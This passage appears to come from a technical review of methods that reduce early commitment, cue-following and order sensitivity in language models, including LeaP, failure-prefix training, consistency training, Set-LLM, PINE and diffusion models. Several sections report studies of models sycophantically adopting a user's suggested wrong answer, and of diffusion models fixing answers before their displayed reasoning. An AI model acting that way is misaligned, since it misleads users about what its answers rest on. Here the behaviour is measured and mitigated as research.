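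The saving came from completing only 16 of the 64 chains, so picking openings at random would have saved just as much. Judging whether the reward model chose well requires comparing its 16 choices with a random 16. In a further test with the 32-billion-parameter model, Liao and colleagues report that selection beat ordinary sampling when the openings were longer than 512 tokens. Openings of 256 tokens gave worse results, perhaps because they contained too little reasoning to judge.

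The method also depends on the reward model giving bad openings low scores. Liao and colleagues got similar results with three different reward models, but they tested the method only on mathematics and science. If the reward model gave high scores to openings based on the reasoning model's mistaken assumption, the method would keep them.

### Exchanging findings between chains

Sharing information between parallel chains before they finish can also help. *Learning from Peers in Reasoning Models* describes a method called LeaP, in which each chain pauses at regular intervals, summarises its progress in at most 256 tokens, and receives summaries from two or four other chains before continuing. The researchers tried passing on the most similar summaries, the most different ones, or a mixture. Similar summaries helped least, presumably because they added little new information.

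The bad openings described earlier lowered the accuracy of the distilled 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model by 19.88 points without LeaP and by 7.81 points with it. The drop also shrank in the other two models shown, though the test used only ten questions per model.

The wider results show how much of this benefit a simple vote already provides. The table gives average accuracy over three mathematics tests with 70 problems in total. The exchange used four summaries, chosen to be as different from one another as possible.

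| DeepSeek distilled model | Average chain | Average chain, with exchange | Vote over 32 | Vote over 32, with exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 23.6% | 25.7% | 36.7% | 35.6% |
| 7B | 42.2% | 48.0% | 57.8% | 60.0% |
| 14B | 53.3% | 60.9% | 66.7% | 67.8% |

Exchange raised the accuracy of an average chain by up to 7.6 points, but it raised the accuracy of the vote by at most 2.2 points and slightly lowered it in the smallest model. Using an average chain with exchange instead of a vote saves almost no computation, because the other chains must run at the same time and a vote over all 32 adds very little. The ordinary vote was also more accurate than an average chain with exchange in all three models.

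## Reducing the effect through training and architecture

Developers can also change the model itself. Further training can help it recover from a bad opening or ignore a cue, and a different attention mask can make the order of a list irrelevant.

### Training on failed openings

In reinforcement learning for mathematics, a model writes several answers to each question, and training makes the correct ones more likely. GRPO, a common algorithm, weights each answer by

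Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average r) / (standard deviation of r)

where rᵢ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If every answer is correct, all the weights are zero and the model learns nothing. With 16 answers per question, this happens 44% of the time on a question that the model solves 95% of the time. Failed answers to such questions are rare, so the model gets little practice in recovering from them.

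Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, start the training from failed openings instead:

1. The model answers each of 7,500 training questions 128 times. The researchers keep the 2,147 questions with 121 to 127 correct answers.
2. They take one wrong answer to each and cut it after 10%, 20% and so on up to 90% of its length.
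3. The model continues from each cut several times, and they choose the cut from which it succeeds closest to half the time.
4. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model for reaching the correct answer from that opening.

This raised the average accuracy of a distilled 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on five mathematics tests from 40.6% to 44.5%. Training on the same questions without the openings gave 40.7%, and training on new questions of medium difficulty gave 44.0%. Cutting every wrong answer in the middle, which skips the third step, gave 44.3%.

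Kim and colleagues tested recovery on 131 questions that every model sometimes solved and sometimes failed. Each model continued from the first 30% of one of its own wrong answers and, separately, from the first 30% of one of its own correct answers.

| Training | No opening | Wrong opening | Correct opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 38.3% | 70.3% |
| Same questions, no openings | 51.9% | 38.8% | 68.4% |
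| Medium questions | 53.1% | 36.2% | 72.2% |
| Failed openings | 53.4% | 46.9% | 65.5% |

Accuracy kept falling as the wrong opening got longer, but it fell more slowly in the model trained on failed openings. That model also gained less from a correct opening. The gap between the last two columns shrank from 32 points to 19, so the training mostly made the model depend less on its opening, whether right or wrong, as one would expect when every opening in the training data comes from a failed answer. Accuracy rose more after wrong openings (8.6 points) than it fell after correct ones (4.8 points). Part of the improvement could also come from milder mistakes in the openings, because each model continued its own wrong answers. The evidence covers only one small model and only mathematics.

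### Training for the same answer with and without a cue

Consistency training aims to stop cues in the prompt, such as "I like answer A, but what do you think?", from changing a model's answer. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) compares two versions. In one, bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), the model first answers the question without the cue, and developers then train it to give the same answer when the cue is present. No one has to supply correct answers, but the model also learns to repeat its own mistakes.

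Activation consistency training (ACT) works on the internal vectors. It minimises the average, over layers and positions, of

‖h(with cue) − h₀(without cue)‖²

where h₀ is the vector from the model before training. It covers only the tokens after the cue. The causal mask already keeps the cue from affecting the tokens before it.

Irpan and colleagues first checked the idea with activation patching. Gemma 2 2B resisted a wrong suggestion 49% of the time. This rose to 86% when they replaced its vectors at every layer with those from the prompt without the cue, but only to 65% when they replaced them at a single layer. BCT and ACT training reduced agreement with wrong suggestions by similar amounts in four Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash, without lowering accuracy on ordinary questions. The test questions were new, but the cues were the same kind as in training and always named a wrong answer.

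In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) filled these gaps using Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They compared BCT and ACT with AttCT, which matches attention patterns, and RMCT, which uses reinforcement learning to equalise how often the model gives the suggested answer with and without the cue. All four methods reduced the effect of the trained cue. On Gemma, BCT and RMCT removed at least three quarters of the effect, while ACT and AttCT removed about half.

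The improvement carried over only partly to five kinds of cue that were absent from training, including an earlier answer planted in the conversation and misleading worked examples. RMCT transferred best, but much of its advantage on Gemma came from a bias toward answering D, which Gemma chose on 54% of questions without a cue after RMCT. A model that answers D regardless of the cue will seem to resist every cue for A, B or C. BCT barely changed Llama's response to the new cues.

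Correct cues lost about as much influence as wrong ones. Gupta and colleagues took questions that the model got wrong without help and suggested either the correct answer or another wrong one. Depending on the method and model, the rate of following correct cues fell by between 2 points less and 7 points more than the rate of following wrong cues.

This is because the cue named the correct answer in 239 of 1,213 training questions, or about 20%. A random guess among four options would be right 25% of the time, so the cues were worth ignoring, and nothing in the prompts distinguished correct cues from incorrect ones. To learn when to trust a suggestion, a model would need examples in which something visible, such as the suggestion's source, predicts whether it is right. Gupta and colleagues tried making BCT's target answers depend on whether the cue was correct, but this mostly weakened the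 whole effect.

The position of the cue mattered too. During training, it always came before the question. When the researchers moved it to the end of the prompt, ACT and AttCT reduced how often the models followed wrong cues by less than a tenth. RMCT on Llama was the least affected. The trained models still used the same attention heads to carry cues to the answer. Resetting those heads corrected 60% to 91% of the remaining errors, while resetting random heads in the same layers corrected at most 12%.

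Training can target order dependence in a similar way. *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models* (2026) describes the usual method of showing each training question with its options in several orders. This reduces order dependence but may not eliminate it. Maya-v1, the more stable of the two models in *Maya a1*, was trained with shuffled options.

### Attention that treats a list as a set

Guaranteeing that early prompt tokens have access to later ones requires changing how the network reads the prompt. The whole prompt is available before the model starts writing, so the causal mask is necessary only for the output. With bidirectional attention over the prompt, as in T5's encoder, early tokens can draw on later ones. In "the old man the boat", the vectors for "man" could then include information from "the boat".

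This change does not remove order dependence, because positional encodings still distinguish the first option from the last. *Set-LLM* (Egressy and Stühmer, 2025) replaces both the mask and the position numbers. If a question fills positions 0 to 5, every option starts at position 6, and positions increase from there within each option. Tokens in one option can attend to the question but not to other options, and tokens in the question can attend to every option.

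Both changes are necessary. Suppose the set contains "Anna loves Paris" and "Ben hates Paris". If the two statements share position numbers and all their words can attend to each other, the network receives the same words at the same positions as it would from "Anna hates Paris" and "Ben loves Paris". Blocking attention between the statements lets the network tell which verb belongs to which subject.

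Egressy and Stühmer prove that, with this restriction, the output is the same for every order of the items. Reordering the items doesn't change their vectors, and later tokens use a weighted sum of those vectors. That sum is the same in any order. The restriction must hold at every layer, as *DeciForm* notes for its own version.

The table shows Gemma 2B's accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a science test with four options per question, after fine-tuning with each combination. In the last column, a question counts as correct only if the model answers it correctly in every order of the options.

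| Mask over the prompt | Position numbers | Average order | Every order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Ordinary | 55.2% | 23.7% |
| Causal | None | 35.7% | 14.8% |
| Bidirectional | Ordinary | 57.6% | 27.5% |
| Bidirectional | Shared between options | 51.3% | 51.3% |
| Options blocked from each other | Shared between options | 57.8% | 57.8% |

Removing the causal mask alone left a gap of 30 points between the two columns, almost as large as before. Removing the position numbers alone left a gap of 21 points, because the mask itself reveals the order. In this model, either the mask or the position numbers are enough to produce strong order dependence.

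Across five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, Set-LLM beat the ordinary version in 18 of 20 comparisons with randomly ordered options, using a single pass. But the researchers had to fine-tune the models for the new design, separately for each test. They also needed 32-bit arithmetic to get identical outputs, because adding numbers in a different order changes the rounding. The options also can't carry labels such as A and B, which would impose an order again.

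Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models*, get the same kind of guarantee without training. Their method, PINE, lets documents attend to each other in both directions but keeps the causal mask within each document. When the network computes the vectors for one document, it treats that document as the last and ranks the others by how strongly the document attends to them, with the most important one closest. The ranking doesn't depend on the documents' original positions. Summing the attention over a document's words, instead of averaging it, replaced the position bias with a bias toward long documents.

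Wang and colleagues tested PINE on judges that choose the better of two responses. They report that PINE raised Llama-3-70B's accuracy on reasoning problems from 78.9% with randomly ordered responses to 87.6%. However, the model without PINE scored 87.8% when the better response always came first and 80.3% when it always came second, so a random order should give about 84%. That would make the gain 3.6 points instead of 8.7. The same calculation for the 8-billion-parameter model reduces the gain from 8.1 points to 0.3. This doesn't affect PINE's consistency, but the accuracy gain looks much smaller than reported.

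With 10 retrieved documents, PINE answered questions 1.2 points better than the ordinary model did on average, but with 20 it was 2.0 points worse. Its unoptimised code took about twice as long as normal for two responses and eight times as long for 20 documents. Blocking attention between the responses without training scored only 56.5% on the reasoning problems with the 8-billion-parameter model, compared with PINE's 73.4%, so Set-LLM's fine-tuning is probably essential to its results.

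These guarantees cover only the order of items in a marked set. A misleading number or a user's opinion has the same influence as before, and the model still writes its answer one token at a time. The guarantees may also matter less for models that reason at length. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) reports strong position bias in models with fewer than 32 billion parameters, but almost none in reasoning models such as DeepSeek-V3.2 in thinking mode.

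### Models that fill in text in any order

Diffusion language models can fill in text in any order instead of writing it left to right. They start with a row of masked positions, predict a token for each one, and keep some of the predictions, usually the most confident. They repeat this until no masks remain. Each prediction can use the tokens already filled in on both sides, so the end of an answer can influence its beginning.

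In the basic design, a revealed token never changes. *Generalized Discrete Diffusion with Self-Correction* (2026) points out that such models have no explicit way to correct themselves. The first tokens are the riskiest because the model has little text to base them on. *Don't Settle Too Early* (2025) notes that these early errors persist through the rest of generation.

Newer designs can revise text they have already revealed. In *LLaDA2.1*, Bie, Cao and colleagues (2026) introduced a model that replaces a revealed token when it assigns a different token a probability above a set threshold. The model works through the text in blocks, though, and according to *Targeted Remasking* (2026), it can't change a block once it's finished. That paper proposes masking a doubtful token again instead of replacing it immediately. *Beyond Replacement* (2026) adds insertion and deletion, because replacing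 a token can't make room for a missing word.

A model that can edit its output may still miss its own mistakes. Yao (2026), in *Self-Generated Error Training for Token Editing in Diffusion Language Models*, observes that LLaDA2.1 learned to edit by correcting random wrong words, but in use it encounters its own fluent, confident errors, a mismatch that is a form of exposure bias. Training the model on its own errors generally improved accuracy and reduced the amount of editing.

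Filling in text in any order can also make early commitment worse. *Answer First, Reason Later* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) recorded when each token became permanent in models of the basic kind. In 73.9% of responses to 500 competition mathematics problems, LLaDA-8B fixed its final answer before most of the reasoning printed above it. A reader would still assume that the answer came from that reasoning.

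Letting the model reveal only positions within 16 places of the first mask forced it to work roughly from left to right and raised accuracy by 8.1 points. The gain shrank to 0.4 points when the model had twice as much space, because it then wrote most of its reasoning before the answer anyway. Another model, Dream-7B, rarely gave its answer before its reasoning on these problems.

To test whether the early answer itself does harm, Yeom and colleagues reserved one position for the answer to a multiple-choice question and blocked it until about halfway through generation. As a control, they blocked a reasoning token that would have become permanent at about the same time.

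| Model | No delay | Reasoning token delayed | Answer delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B | 86.7% | 87.5% | 90.0% |
| LLaDA-1.5 | 87.5% | 88.4% | 90.6% |
| Dream-7B | 55.3% | 55.8% | 69.7% |

Delaying the answer helped every model more than delaying another token did, which is good evidence that fixing an answer early lowers accuracy. The models fixed their answers much earlier in this format than in ordinary text, so the effect may not be the same size there.

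An early answer can be correct. *Diffusion Language Models Know the Answer Before Decoding* (2025) finds that LLaDA-8B's top prediction often settles on the correct answer well before decoding ends. The best generation order also varies by model. On a programming test in *Rethinking the Generation Order of Block Diffusion Language Models* (2026), left-to-right order gave the highest score for two models but the lowest for LLaDA-8B.

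In a diffusion model, one can also erase an answer and let the model fill it in again. Liao and Li (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the State*, tested whether this lets new evidence change the outcome. Three models began answering 150 multiple-choice questions and received the evidence at step 20 of 32. At step 24, the researchers erased either the answer alone or both the answer and the reasoning.

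| Erased | Accuracy with correct evidence |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 41.3% |
| Answer | 55.6% |
| Answer and reasoning | 96.7% |

When only the answer was missing, the models often produced the old answer again from the remaining reasoning. To confirm that the reasoning caused this, Liao and Li replaced it with reasoning that the model had written when given the opposite evidence. This moved the new answer 28 points further toward the other conclusion than the same tokens did in shuffled order.

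Erasing everything the model has written is more like starting again than revising, and an ordinary language model can also start again. In the same test, full erasure reached 99%, while the best partial erasure reached 70%. Starting again also leaves the model open to bad evidence. When the late evidence was false, the models adopted the wrong answer it supported 90% of the time. With open-ended answers, erasing the reasoning as well gave large gains in two of the models and almost none in Dream.

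Diffusion models that fix each token once they reveal it therefore still commit early, although they may commit to a different part of the text first. Neither experiment used a model that can edit its own tokens, such as LLaDA2.1, so it is unclear how much editing would help.

### Text in which order carries meaning

Egressy and Stühmer also trained a version of Gemma 2B with neither position numbers nor a causal mask, which treats the whole prompt as an unordered collection of words. Its accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, was 49.1%, compared with 78.3% for the ordinary model. This is still well above the 20% expected from guessing, so many of the questions can be answered from the words alone, but most uses of language also depend on word order. For example, a program that sets x to 3, adds 1 and then doubles the result gives 8, while one that doubles first gives 7.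 An agent told to back up a disk and then wipe it would lose the data if it reversed the steps.

The difficult cases are lists that look unordered but aren't. Wang and colleagues applied PINE to the conditions in mathematical word problems and improved accuracy, which makes sense if each condition stands alone. But in some problems the order of the conditions changes the answer. If Tom has six apples, buys four more and then gives away half, he ends up with five, but he would have seven if he gave away half before buying the others.

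Before the model reads a prompt, someone therefore has to decide which parts form a set. *Reducing Permutation Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), which applies shared positions and blocked attention to models that also read images, defines these parts in advance for each task. If a developer marks the steps of a recipe as a set by mistake, the model will give the same answer for every arrangement of the steps, so a test for order dependence will not detect the mistake.
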